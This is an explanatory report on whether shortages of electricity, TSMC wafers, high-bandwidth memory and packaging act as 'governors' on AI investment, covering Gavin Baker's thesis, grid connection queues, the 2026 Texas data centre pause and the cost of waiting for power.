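# Power and chip supply as governors on the pace of AI

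## The claim that power and TSMC's caution act as governors on AI

Since late 2025, several investors and analysts have argued that shortages of electricity and advanced chips hold back the growth of artificial intelligence (AI), and that this is fortunate. Much of the argument depends on Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips and has built factories more slowly than its customers would like. The best-known version treats scarce power and TSMC's caution as *governors*, meaning things that restrain growth more strongly the faster it happens. On this view, they keep the AI industry from building far too much, far too quickly, and then crashing.

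### From money to working compute

The AI industry is short of compute, the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI systems. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. They use some of the compute themselves and rent much of the rest to others, including AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Their spending on long-lived assets like chips and buildings is called capital expenditure.

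A large part of that money goes on AI processors. Nvidia designs the best-known ones, and Google and Amazon design their own, but foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, manufacture them. TSMC is the largest foundry. The industry usually measures a foundry's output in wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made. Only Samsung and Intel also make leading-edge chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, and TSMC makes more than 90% of the total.

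An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, names SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron as the memory makers that TSMC would have to compete with if it entered their business. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory chips into one unit. TSMC does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, as Mint notes, so even a chip made in its Arizona factories has to cross the Pacific before anyone can use it.

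The finished units then go into a data centre, which needs cooling, networking and a great deal of electricity. There they train new AI systems or run existing ones for users.

Each working unit needs all of these inputs. Suppose that in one year the world has enough processors for ten million units, memory for eight million, packaging for nine million and power for twelve million. The industry gets eight million working units, and the spare processors go unused. Memory is then the *binding constraint*, the input whose shortage sets total output, and adding power or processors would not raise output without more memory.

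Companies also spend money on compute years before it is available. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* records that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build. He expected that year's spending to add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. The time between ordering capacity and being able to use it is called the *lead time*. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, an interview with the chip analyst Dylan Patel, the interviewer pointed out that the four hyperscalers' planned capital expenditure for 2026, about $600 billion, would rent nearly 50 gigawatts of compute for a year at going rates. (The industry sizes data centres by the electricity they draw, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.) Nobody expected anything like that much compute to come online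 that year, and much of the money was for compute that would arrive later.

### Baker's thesis

Gavin Baker gave the fullest statement of the governor argument in December 2025 on the investing podcast Invest Like the Best. Baker is the managing partner of Atreides Management, an investment firm that oversees $7 billion, according to Capital Allocators' *Gavin Baker*. The podcast's host, Patrick O'Shaughnessy, suggested that gluts always follow shortages and asked whether compute would follow the same pattern.

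In a transcript from Versolexis, Baker said that chipmaking used to swing between shortage and glut, but that he could see no true cycle since the late 1990s because TSMC had been so good at pooling demand and smoothing supply. He said TSMC was now expanding more slowly than its customers wanted because its managers were terrified of an overbuild, meaning more capacity than they could sell at prices that cover its cost. TSMC might therefore, by itself, be "the governor putting the brakes on the bubble". Together with power, that made "two really powerful natural governors", and he thought governors were good. But if TSMC stopped holding back just as data centres in orbit removed the limit on power, which he put five or six years away, he expected an overbuild to follow very fast.

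The most concise summary of the thesis, "smoother and longer is good", comes right after this passage. The automated transcript attributes it to O'Shaughnessy, the host, but also seems to attribute parts of Baker's answers to him, so either man could have said it.

Baker welcomed TSMC's restraint but thought it was a mistake for the company. Intel had empty factories, and chip designers would fill them if the shortage went on long enough. He therefore thought TSMC had good reason to drop its restraint.

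By May 2026 Baker thought TSMC's wafer supply was a more reliable governor than power. Turbine makers had announced large expansions, and he expected the power shortage to start easing in 2027 or 2028 unless politics or regulation got in the way. In *Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models*, published by The Transcript Desk, he begins with the bubbles in canals, railways and the internet. In each, enthusiastic investors funded construction until supply exceeded demand and prices crashed, and the crash was worst where the builders had borrowed. This time, he said, the hyperscalers were paying mostly out of operating cash flow and their processors were fully in use, but he still thought history gave investors reason to expect a bubble. He was hopeful because companies can't overbuild if they can't buy enough chips.

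He estimated that Nvidia could sell $2 trillion of processors in 2026 or 2027, and maybe as much as $3 trillion, if TSMC expanded as fast as Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, wanted. He thought sales somewhere around that level would mean an overbuild. If the bubble never came, he said, the world ought to "throw a party for Taiwan Semi".

The $2 trillion is a guess, and Baker gave no calculation for it. Within days of that interview, 自由財經's *台積電是「AI泡沫」唯一救星！華爾街大佬一語道破*, a Taiwanese press report, said he had given a figure of $1.5 trillion for 2027 if TSMC doubled or tripled its capacity. Either figure is far more than the roughly $600 billion that the four hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026 on everything, buildings included. Customers would presumably have had to borrow much of the difference, and Baker thinks borrowing is what makes crashes severe. The $2 trillion figure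 is more useful as a sign of how far he believes demand has outrun supply than as a sales forecast.

He did not expect the restraint to last on its own. He predicted that either Intel or Samsung would eventually lose discipline and expand, and that the others would then have to follow. He hoped TSMC would build enough to stop either rival from taking well over 30% of the market, but not enough to end the scarcity. That is a narrow target, and there is little sign that TSMC is aiming at it. In June 2026, Wei told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

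Baker also has a financial interest, since his firm was a venture investor in Cerebras, which makes AI processors. In December he explained that a power shortage favours the most advanced chips, because a buyer who is short of electricity wants the most output per watt and hardly cares what the chip costs. He said this excited him as an investor. Someone with stakes in chip companies profits from scarcity today and would profit more from a lasting boom. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to check the facts elsewhere, including whether processors really are fully in use.

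### The same brake, seen as a cost

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had made a similar diagnosis in January 2026 but drawn nearly the opposite lesson. He noted that TSMC's capital expenditure fell in both 2023 and 2024, just after the release of ChatGPT had set off the hyperscalers' spending. Because factories take years to build, he argued, that caution explained the current shortage. He described TSMC as a brake on the AI buildout that was "being pressed harder than ever", because the company's investment was still growing more slowly than its customers'.

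Thompson thought TSMC's behaviour was perfectly rational. He still considered it a problem, because Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta were reporting more demand than they could serve, and because TSMC's caution shifts risk onto its customers. He proposed that those customers make Intel or Samsung a real alternative, which is what Baker expects to end TSMC's restraint.

The two also differ on power. In December, Baker named power as a governor alongside TSMC's caution, but Stratechery names only TSMC's caution. Thompson relied on Wei, who had told investors that the cloud companies had planned their power supply five or six years earlier and now regarded TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck. Wei was repeating a customer's account, which is weaker evidence than an independent assessment of the grid. But if he was right, power was doing little to slow AI in early 2026.

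The analyst Ben Bajarin described the bottleneck in September 2026 as a kind of safety valve that delays overinvestment, according to 鲍, in *AI瓶颈大辩论*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Michael Parekh, a technology commentator, calls TSMC the "Fed of AI", after the American central bank. But a central bank manages the pace of an economy on purpose, while Baker and Thompson both think TSMC is just trying not to go broke. In November 2026, Parekh reported, TSMC's board approved investments of up to $500 million each in OpenAI and Anthropic. Those amounts are small compared with its factory budget, but the investments would be odd if TSMC's job were to restrain these companies.

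### Governors and fixed limits

"Governor" is a stronger claim than "brake" or "bottleneck", and it needs checking. A governor slows moderate growth a little and rapid growth a lot, and eases off when growth slackens. A *fixed limit*, by contrast, has no effect until growth reaches it, however fast that growth is. It can also flatten a boom, but only if it is at the right level, and lifting it can release all the held-back demand at once.

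TSMC's output is nearly fixed in any single year. However much customers ask for, it can't make many more wafers until its next factories open.

Memory prices act much more like a governor. When AI companies buy faster, the price of memory rises and each dollar of capital expenditure buys fewer working systems. In December 2025, Baker said memory prices could become another governor if the price of DRAM, the standard type of working memory, started rising by multiples rather than percentages. By November 2026, an intense shortage had raised memory prices sharply, according to reporting that Parekh quotes.

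There may be a similar loop in the machines that chip factories use. At a groundbreaking ceremony for a new factory in Arizona, Wei joked that his customers should stop pestering TSMC and go after the toolmakers, who weren't delivering enough equipment. 聯合新聞網's *魏哲家催設備 幽默點名在場供應商* reports, without attributing the explanation to anyone, that the toolmakers are short of memory and power-management chips because AI customers have locked up the supply for years ahead. If that is correct, the AI boom is slowing production of the machines it needs to continue, and the slowdown gets worse as the boom grows. This fits the definition of a governor better than anything TSMC's managers have decided, and it has nothing to do with their caution.

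To act as a governor, TSMC's caution would have to tighten as demand sped up. Some of Wei's remarks suggest that it does. He told investors in January 2026 that a budget of $52–56 billion made him very nervous, and that he had spent three or four months checking with his customers, and with their customers, that the demand was real. But spending still rose. TSMC's capital expenditure was $41 billion in 2025, and by October its forecast for 2026 was $60–64 billion, about 50% more. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that nearly 20 factories and packaging plants are in development. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that TSMC raised its sales growth forecast to 44% in October without changing its capital budget. But with less than three months of the year left, and perhaps with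 machines arriving late, TSMC may not have had much more to spend money on.

So TSMC looks more like a company that keeps raising the limit on chip supply, two or three years after its customers ask, than like a governor on AI. The delay matters because a late response to demand can steady a market or destabilise it.

### Three claims in one

Baker concludes within a few sentences that TSMC's slowness is a good thing. He makes three claims in doing so, and a reader could accept any of them while doubting the rest.

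One claim is that the limits bind, meaning that the industry would have more working compute today if it had more wafers or more electricity. The evidence for this would be prices, delivery times, and whether processors sit idle for lack of power or powered buildings lack processors. Executives' statements that they could sell more if they had more are some evidence, but those executives are also trying to reassure shareholders about enormous budgets. Because the scarcest input sets the total, it takes extra evidence to show that power and chips both bind, perhaps in different places or different years.

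Another claim is that the limits smooth growth, but slower growth isn't necessarily smoother. To smooth the boom, a shortage has to lower the peak without deepening the fall afterwards, and it might deepen the fall instead. Jay Goldberg, Bajarin's opponent in the September debate that 鲍 describes, expects factories started during the shortage to open at about the same time in 2028, just as customers who ordered the same chips from several suppliers cancel the duplicates. If he is right, the limits hold back growth now but make the bust worse. The record of earlier shortages would help to assess this, as would an estimate of how much of today's demand is real.

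Baker is talking about growth in investment, which is different from how quickly AI systems improve. A shortage of compute could affect one more than the other.

Data on wafers can't settle the claim that smoother growth is better, because the answer depends on who is asking and what they care about. An investor who remembers the crash of 2000 wants to avoid another one. A hyperscaler turning customers away is losing revenue now, and Thompson sides with the hyperscalers. People who worry about how fast AI is arriving may welcome a delay even if it costs investors money, while anyone who thinks past bubbles left useful railways and cables behind may prefer a bubble.

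## How electricity limits the building of data centres

Electricity was one of the two governors in Baker's original argument, and it holds AI back mostly by making companies wait. The lines, transformers and power plants that serve a data centre usually take longer to build than the data centre itself, so a developer can end up with a finished building and no power. Some developers now pay a good deal to avoid that wait, and how far electricity limits AI depends largely on how many can do so.

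### From site to first power

A developer that wants to open a one-gigawatt data centre in the United States has to find land, water and finance, then ask for a connection to the grid. The grid operator studies whether its lines and substations could carry the extra load at the hour of highest demand in the year, and which ones it would have to upgrade. Someone then has to order transformers, build any new lines and, if the region has no spare generation, build a power plant. Meanwhile, the developer needs state permits and the town's consent.

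*From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) puts construction at 18 to 36 months and the grid work at 5 to 10 years. The table below breaks this down. The figure for new lines comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. The figures for transformers and turbines come from a later IEA report, as summarised by currentclimatedp in *The IEA Weighs in*. The study time is for PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in much of the US Midwest and East. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), PJM wants to replace its present process with a single 12-month one, which it claims in its filing should be twice as fast.

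| Step | Lead time | What can run alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection study | 12 months under PJM's proposal, perhaps two years now | Buying the site, local permits, early equipment orders |
| Constructing the data centre | 18–36 months | All the work on the grid |
| Large transformers | 2–3 years | Construction |
| New transmission lines | 4–8 years in advanced economies | Construction |
| Gas turbines for a new power plant | About 5 years | Construction, and design of the plant |

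Because most of these steps run in parallel, the slowest one determines the total time. If nearby lines have spare capacity, a developer that orders its transformers early might have power in about three years. If it needs a new line or a new gas plant, it will wait much longer, and the finished data centre could stand without power for years. Lead times therefore vary widely by location. Song and colleagues give two and a half years for Dallas, five for Atlanta, seven for Virginia and ten for Amsterdam and Tokyo.

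The time needed for local approval varies. The process can run alongside the grid study, but a refusal ends the project even if the other work is well advanced. Song and colleagues note that in 2026 Detroit's city council passed a resolution against unrestricted water use by data centres, and a nearby utility authority cut off one data centre's water for 12 months. Grid operators in Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands had stopped taking new applications.

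Residents also worry about their bills, but the evidence is mixed. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found data centres raised American wholesale electricity prices by 2% to 6% on average between 2021 and 2025. The IEA sees no consistent link between data centre growth and higher prices, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. Both could be right, because a data centre that uses spare capacity and covers its own costs can spread the grid's fixed costs over more customers, while one that needs new lines can push costs onto its neighbours.

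### Energy, peaks and connections

A power shortage can mean too little energy over the year, too little generating capacity at the busiest hours, or too few connections.

Electricity limits data centres locally rather than globally, because their growth is concentrated. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres far exceed the peak demand that the local grid can support. Worldwide, data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of global demand, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, puts the 2030 figure at 1,000. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency tracked 93 purpose-built AI sites, whose capacity had grown tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts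 and should reach about 50 when construction finishes.

PJM does have a shortage at the peak. It holds auctions in which power plant operators promise, years ahead, that their plants will be available when demand is highest. The July 2026 auction, for the year starting in 2028, fell 6,831 megawatts short of what PJM considers necessary for reliability, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM's Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). The missing power would supply nearly seven of our one-gigawatt data centres. PJM expects its peak to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, and data centres account for 30 of them, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026).

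However, such shortages last only a few hours at a time. Grid operators usually assume that a new data centre will draw its maximum power during the year's worst hour, and refuse to connect it if the lines can't carry that much. An analysis that Song and colleagues cite found that the American grid could take 76 gigawatts of new load, a tenth of the country's peak demand, if operators could curtail that load by 0.25%.

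Grid connections can be scarce even where generation is plentiful. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in connection queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, though that figure includes power plants and batteries as well as data centres. The agency thinks that better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects to connect in the near term. If so, much of the shortage comes from the rules rather than a lack of copper or fuel, and changing the rules could relieve it faster than building new power plants.

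### Why the queues overstate demand

In August 2026, ERCOT, which operates the main Texas grid, had requests for 474 gigawatts of new load, about 90% of it from data centres. Texas's record demand is 91 gigawatts, set on 22 July (Casper 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

The people who run the Texas grid do not believe that the 474 gigawatts in its queue reflect real demand. Many grid operators used to serve applicants in the order they applied, which encouraged developers to apply before they had a firm plan. A developer choosing between five sites could request a gigawatt at each, so the queues would show five gigawatts of demand instead of one. Developers can also file duplicate requests with different grid operators, which makes the duplicates harder to spot. Other applicants have no customer and hope to find one once they have a place in the queue.

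Grid operators have started to weed out speculative connection requests. Several now give priority to the projects that are readiest to build. A 2025 Texas law requires applicants to prove that they control a site, pay for most of the upgrades they need and disclose duplicate requests within the state (Kern, *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, 2026). ERCOT required security of $50,000 per megawatt for a project to enter Batch Zero, its first group study of large users (Mondaq, *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026).

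National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that when ERCOT sorted its applicants in September, it put 204 projects (66.4 gigawatts) in its top tier and 158 (127.9 gigawatts) in a second, and left 373 (302.2 gigawatts) out of Batch Zero. The excluded projects may be real but not yet ready. Even so, the top tier is a far better guide to demand than the headline number. If all of it were built and ran at once, it would add nearly three-quarters to the state's record peak demand.

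### Texas closes the gate

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre that wanted to join ERCOT's grid. The audit covered their finances, ownership, power and water use, and effects on neighbours, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). ERCOT postponed Batch Zero the same day and stopped giving data centres of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres until the audit was complete.

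Abbott had welcomed the industry. But La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* describes how opposition had grown all year among both Democrats and Republicans, who worried about the grid, pollution from new gas generators, and water in a drought-prone state. On 3 November Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws.

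The regulator resumed issuing permits on 16 November, but the pause on connections was a separate order. National Law Review reported no known public notice lifting that pause as of 28 November, although many people took the return of permits to mean that the freeze was over. ERCOT was due to report by 10 December, and Hinojosa takes office in January.

Governor Abbott's pause on data centre interconnections in Texas may not apply to a site that generates all its own power and never joins the grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Kern finds that most projects under construction in Texas have their own power and a customer waiting. These include OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, where Oracle has delivered six of eight buildings, and a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft with no grid connection.

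The political reaction in Texas is closer to a true governor than a transformer shortage is, because it grew stronger as construction continued. But it is crude, because it stopped projects that were ready to build along with speculative ones, while developers who could afford a private power plant could still go ahead.

Federal rules are changing too, but more slowly. On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states, ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for large users or propose new ones. ERCOT, which is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction, wasn't among them. One commissioner, David LaCerte, said FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find their own (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

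The operators answered in November, but their answers don't form a national rule. PJM would connect a data centre sooner if the centre could cut its power use within five minutes of being told to. New England's operator would require customers who want guaranteed service to bring new power supply. PJM doesn't expect to open the first window for its faster study until late November 2027, so no project is likely to finish that study before late 2028.

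FERC has also blocked most of a tougher plan, under which PJM would have curtailed large users that didn't bring matching new generation. FERC ruled in October that the plan intruded on the powers of the states and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. PJM expects the region to run short of power from 2027, and it now has fewer ways to decide whose power to cut.

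### Ways round the grid

The obvious way to avoid the queue is to burn gas on site. Orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, citing the IEA's November outlook, reports that by August 2026 developers had plans for about 180 gigawatts of new gas plants linked to American data centres, nearly as much as the European Union's entire gas-fired capacity.

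Plans for gas plants have the same weakness as requests for connections, and they also need turbines that nobody can deliver quickly. Earlier in 2026 the IEA counted 70 gigawatts of proposed on-site power at data centres, but builders had started on only 5.6. To avoid the wait for large turbines, some developers rent turbines or use smaller equipment, such as piston engines or fuel cells, the latter of which turn gas into electricity without burning it. They still need a gas supply. As currentclimatedp reads it, the IEA is unenthusiastic about on-site power in general. A plant that serves a single customer can't draw on other plants when a machine fails, so its owner has to buy spare machines, which raises the cost.

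Solar panels with batteries need no fuel and avoid the wait for turbines, but they need a lot of land and sun. If panels average a quarter of their rated output, a data centre running constantly at one gigawatt would need about four gigawatts of panels. At the land use engineers usually assume, those would take up around 17,000 acres, or 68 square kilometres. The batteries also have to power the site through its longest cloudy spell, and the length of that spell affects the cost more than the site's average sunshine does.

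A developer can also stay on the grid and agree to stop drawing power from it when supply is short. Batteries make this easier because they can keep the processors running during those periods. This is probably the cheapest alternative where the rules allow it, though a company that serves users around the clock may not accept it without backup.

Baker expects that putting data centres in orbit will eventually remove the limit on power. Sunlight is almost continuous in some orbits, and data centres there would not need county permits.

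One objection to putting data centres in space is heat. In a vacuum, a machine can only lose heat by radiating it. At room temperature, a flat panel radiates about 900 watts per square metre from its two faces together, so a gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiators, as well as about three square kilometres of solar panels. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but the processors would have to tolerate the heat. The operator would also have to launch all this equipment and could not easily replace broken chips. SpaceX, whose rockets would be an obvious choice for the launches, has just obtained its permit for a $24 billion data centre on the ground in Texas.

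For data centres in orbit, the economics may be a bigger obstacle than the engineering. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing, as the next calculation shows, so cheaper power would save little. The advantage of orbit would have to be that it is faster to build there than to build a solar farm in the desert. Moving to orbit also would not relieve a shortage of chips.

### What a year's wait costs

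Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) made the most careful attempt to price the delay, in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*. They modelled a data centre hour by hour at 4,317 locations across the continental United States, accounting for cooling, local weather and the electricity lost in each conversion. They compared four power sources: the grid, on-site gas with diesel backup, and two versions of solar with batteries. One solar version converts the panels' direct current (DC) into the alternating current that grids use, and the other keeps it as DC throughout. Each on-site system had to meet the full load for at least 99% of the hours in a year.

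For each option they calculated a levelised cost, which is the lifetime cost of the system divided by the energy it delivers, with both discounted to present values. They then added the value of computing lost while the owner waits for power:

value of lost compute = number of processors × idle hours × rental price per hour

The analysis used a rental price of $2.40 an hour for an H100, an older Nvidia processor. It assumed that solar and batteries take two years to build and gas about four. For the grid, it used the typical wait in each region, which ranged from two and a half to five years.

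The grid was usually the cheapest source of power when the comparison left out the compute lost while waiting for power. Including that loss made DC solar cheapest in 85% of locations and the grid in the other 15%. If gas plants took three years instead of four, DC solar's share fell to about 55%, with gas at 35% and the grid at 9%. Keeping the power as DC saved 18% on average over converting it, but getting power sooner made a larger difference.

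The paper's figures imply that a data centre with 100,000 of these processors needs about 131 megawatts, or 1.31 kilowatts per processor. DC solar in West Texas costs $0.27 per kilowatt-hour, compared with the paper's grid price of $0.055 in Houston. The comparison is rough because the two places are several hundred miles apart.

- On-site solar costs about 35 cents per processor-hour and grid power about 7 cents. The extra 28 cents is around 12% of the $2.40 rental price.
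- Over a year, and with every processor at full load, the dearer power adds about $250 million to the bill.
- A year without power loses 100,000 × 8,760 × $2.40, or about $2.1 billion of rental revenue.

One year's revenue would therefore pay for about eight and a half years of the more expensive power. But the solar plant lasts 25 years, and most of its cost comes at the start. At the paper's discount rate of 7%, the extra cost over the plant's life is worth just under $3 billion today. A one-year head start doesn't quite cover that, and the developer needs closer to a year and a half. This matches the paper's map, which shows the grid as the better choice in East Texas, where the grid takes three years and solar takes two. Where the grid takes five years, the developer would lose more than $6 billion by waiting, about twice the extra cost of solar.

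A one-gigawatt site would hold about 760,000 of these processors and lose about $16 billion of revenue in a year, or $44 million a day. The $50,000 per megawatt that ERCOT asked for is therefore little more than one day's revenue. It may deter a speculator with no customer, but it won't stop a large company from keeping places in several queues. These numbers also strengthen the case for flexible load. If a curtailment of 0.25% means switching off for about 22 hours a year, the site would lose $40 million of revenue.

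I trust the direction of the paper's result more than its size, because rental revenue isn't profit. A company that knows its power will be late can delay buying processors, so it loses only what it would have earned after paying for them. In the median location, DC solar and the grid cost the same when a processor-hour is worth $1.61. If waiting lets a company avoid costs equal to even a third of the $2.40, the grid becomes the better choice in about half the country.

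The calculation also holds only if a late data centre leaves processors idle. An owner with powered space elsewhere can install them there, and if processors are scarcer than power, someone will nearly always have room for them. The delay is then still expensive for the company with the late building, but the industry as a whole may lose little computing.

Other simplifications could bias the comparison in either direction. The paper assumes solar takes two years everywhere and doesn't model local differences in permitting, and some of the DC equipment isn't yet sold at scale. Its grid waits are those of power plants that joined the queue, because there is no comparable record for data centres. It also leaves out the cost of upgrading the grid, which new rules increasingly charge to the data centre, so grid power looks cheaper than it is.

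### Can buyers pay their way past the shortage?

Song and colleagues consider energy and grid connections the main constraint on new data centres. Newkirk and colleagues' figures suggest that a rich enough buyer can get round that constraint for about an eighth of what its computing is worth. Each view may be true of a different kind of company. Hyperscalers can fund a private power plant, while a smaller firm that rents a building in Virginia has to wait for a grid connection.

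A company that stops waiting for a grid connection still has to wait for turbines, transformers or batteries, and Newkirk and colleagues expect the spare power plants and rental turbines that firms now rely on to run out. If all the hyperscalers tried to buy their way past the grid in the same year, equipment prices would rise and deliveries would be delayed. Power acts as a governor in this respect, because avoiding the grid gets more expensive as more companies do it.

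The IEA expects the industry to slow only a little. In its November outlook, it lowered its forecast to allow for grid delays and shortages of power equipment, memory and advanced packaging, which it expects to persist in the coming years. It still expects data centres' electricity use to double by 2030, growing about 15% a year, compared with 17% in 2025.

Baker forecast that the shortage would begin to ease in 2027 or 2028, barring political or regulatory obstacles, which have since appeared in Texas. His dates also look too early for data centres that depend on the grid. PJM's plan to buy emergency generating capacity gives new plants until the year starting in 2032 to open, and FERC has put the plan on hold until the end of February 2027. His dates could be about right for data centres off the grid, since a developer that ordered solar panels and batteries at the end of 2026 might have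 them running by the end of 2028.

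## How factories, memory and tools limit the supply of AI chips

A data centre with its own solar farm still needs processors, and a chip factory is far harder to build privately than a power plant. Making processors requires wafers, memory, packaging and the lithography machines that print patterns on the wafers. Packaging was the scarcest input at the end of 2024. Memory became the scarcest during 2025, and in 2026 the newest wafers ran short as well.

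### From a blank wafer to a finished processor

TSMC puts a blank wafer, 30 centimetres across, through thousands of steps that add or remove material. To control where the material goes, a lithography machine uses a kind of stencil called a mask to project a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. A wafer on TSMC's 3-nanometre process needs about 70 masks, according to Patel, and about 20 of those need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. EUV light can draw the finest lines because its wavelength is very short. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

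"3-nanometre" (3nm) is the name of a generation of manufacturing technology, called a node. AI processors have mostly used the 5nm node, which includes a variant sold as 4nm, and are now moving to 3nm. TSMC began volume production at 2nm in late 2025.

The finished wafer is cut into dies, the individual pieces of silicon, and some of them turn out to be defective. Meanwhile, a memory maker stacks DRAM chips into HBM. TSMC's main packaging process, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), then sets the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. If packaging fails, the dies and the memory are lost too. The number of wafers needed is therefore:

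wafers = processors ÷ (processors per wafer if every die worked × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

At advanced nodes, between 50% and 85% of dies usually work, according to *Methodology*, which documents a dataset on chip components from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry. *Methodology* assumes that the logic dies, which do the calculating, leave the factory about ten weeks before the processor ships, and that packaging starts about eight weeks before. So a factory with spare capacity can make more chips within months, though building that capacity takes years.

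Chip designers can't easily replace HBM with ordinary memory. An AI processor constantly fetches data from memory, and all of it has to cross the edge of the chip, where space is limited. A stack of the newest type, HBM4, has 2,048 connections that each carry about 10 billion bits a second, or about 2.5 terabytes a second in total along roughly 13 millimetres of edge. By Patel's calculation, ordinary DRAM carries 64 to 128 gigabytes a second in the same space, so the processor would spend most of its time waiting for data.

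### Who used what in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. It multiplied each designer's chip sales by the components in each chip and compared the results with total supply. It calculated wafer supply from TSMC's revenue and estimates of wafer prices, and took the size of the HBM market from Micron. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so that figure comes from industry analysts' estimates.

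Epoch has since revised the shares to about 90% of HBM, 87% of CoWoS and 10% of logic. The change in the logic figure, from 12% to 10%, is unimportant, and timing probably explains part of it. The original version assumed that logic dies leave the factory 16 weeks before the processor ships. The later one assumes 10 weeks, which shifts the comparison to a later period, when TSMC was making more wafers.

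Epoch concluded that packaging and memory, rather than logic, were limiting the supply of AI chips. The evidence for packaging is good because the estimate compares the capacity chip designers used with the total TSMC had available. Designers used 98% of it at the end of 2024 and 99% in early 2025. TSMC then nearly doubled its capacity within a year, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000, and the share designers used fell to around 85%.

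The four designers' 90% share of HBM is weaker evidence of a shortage. Memory makers produce HBM almost entirely for AI, so AI companies would buy nearly all of it even in a glut. The designers' share also rose because American export controls cut off Chinese buyers at the end of 2024. Sales and prices are more convincing. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the EUV machines.

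Logic chips were different because an AI company that wanted more could outbid a phone maker instead of waiting for a new factory. TSMC's advanced lines were busy, but about nine-tenths of their output went into phones, PCs and other products.

### The crowd at 3 nanometres

That option is disappearing as AI processors move to 3nm. Epoch's 10–12% figure combines the 5nm and 3nm nodes. In 2025, most AI processors used the 5nm family, while the 3nm lines mainly served phones and PCs. Apple probably bought more 3nm wafers that year than all four AI designers combined. In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin processors, Google's latest TPUs and Amazon's Trainium3 all use 3nm, as do many of the CPUs and networking chips installed alongside them.

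*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), published by Patel's research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These figures cover only one node and include CPUs and networking chips, so they don't measure growth in AI's total use of advanced wafers. But at 86%, AI chip buyers could gain little more 3nm capacity by outbidding other customers, because only 14% would be left.

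Wei said in April 2026 that TSMC does not normally add capacity to a node once it has reached its target, but was doing so for 3nm, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. The first new factory, in Tainan in southern Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027. 聯合新聞網 reports that in October TSMC brought forward its second Arizona factory slightly, to the third quarter of 2027, and announced another 3nm factory in Tainan for the first half of 2028. A factory in Japan should follow in 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double its 2nm capacity in 2027, which should free up 3nm capacity as phone chips move to 2nm.

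Until then TSMC can only get more output from its existing buildings. It lacks cleanroom space, the dust-free floor on which the machines stand. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its 3nm lines at more than 100% of their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some production steps to other factories. Focus Taiwan reports that it is also converting 5nm lines in Taiwan to 3nm. But Nvidia's Blackwell processors still use the 5nm family, and Chiam and colleagues expected them to outsell Rubin in 2026. Converting a line may therefore increase output of one AI processor at the expense of another.

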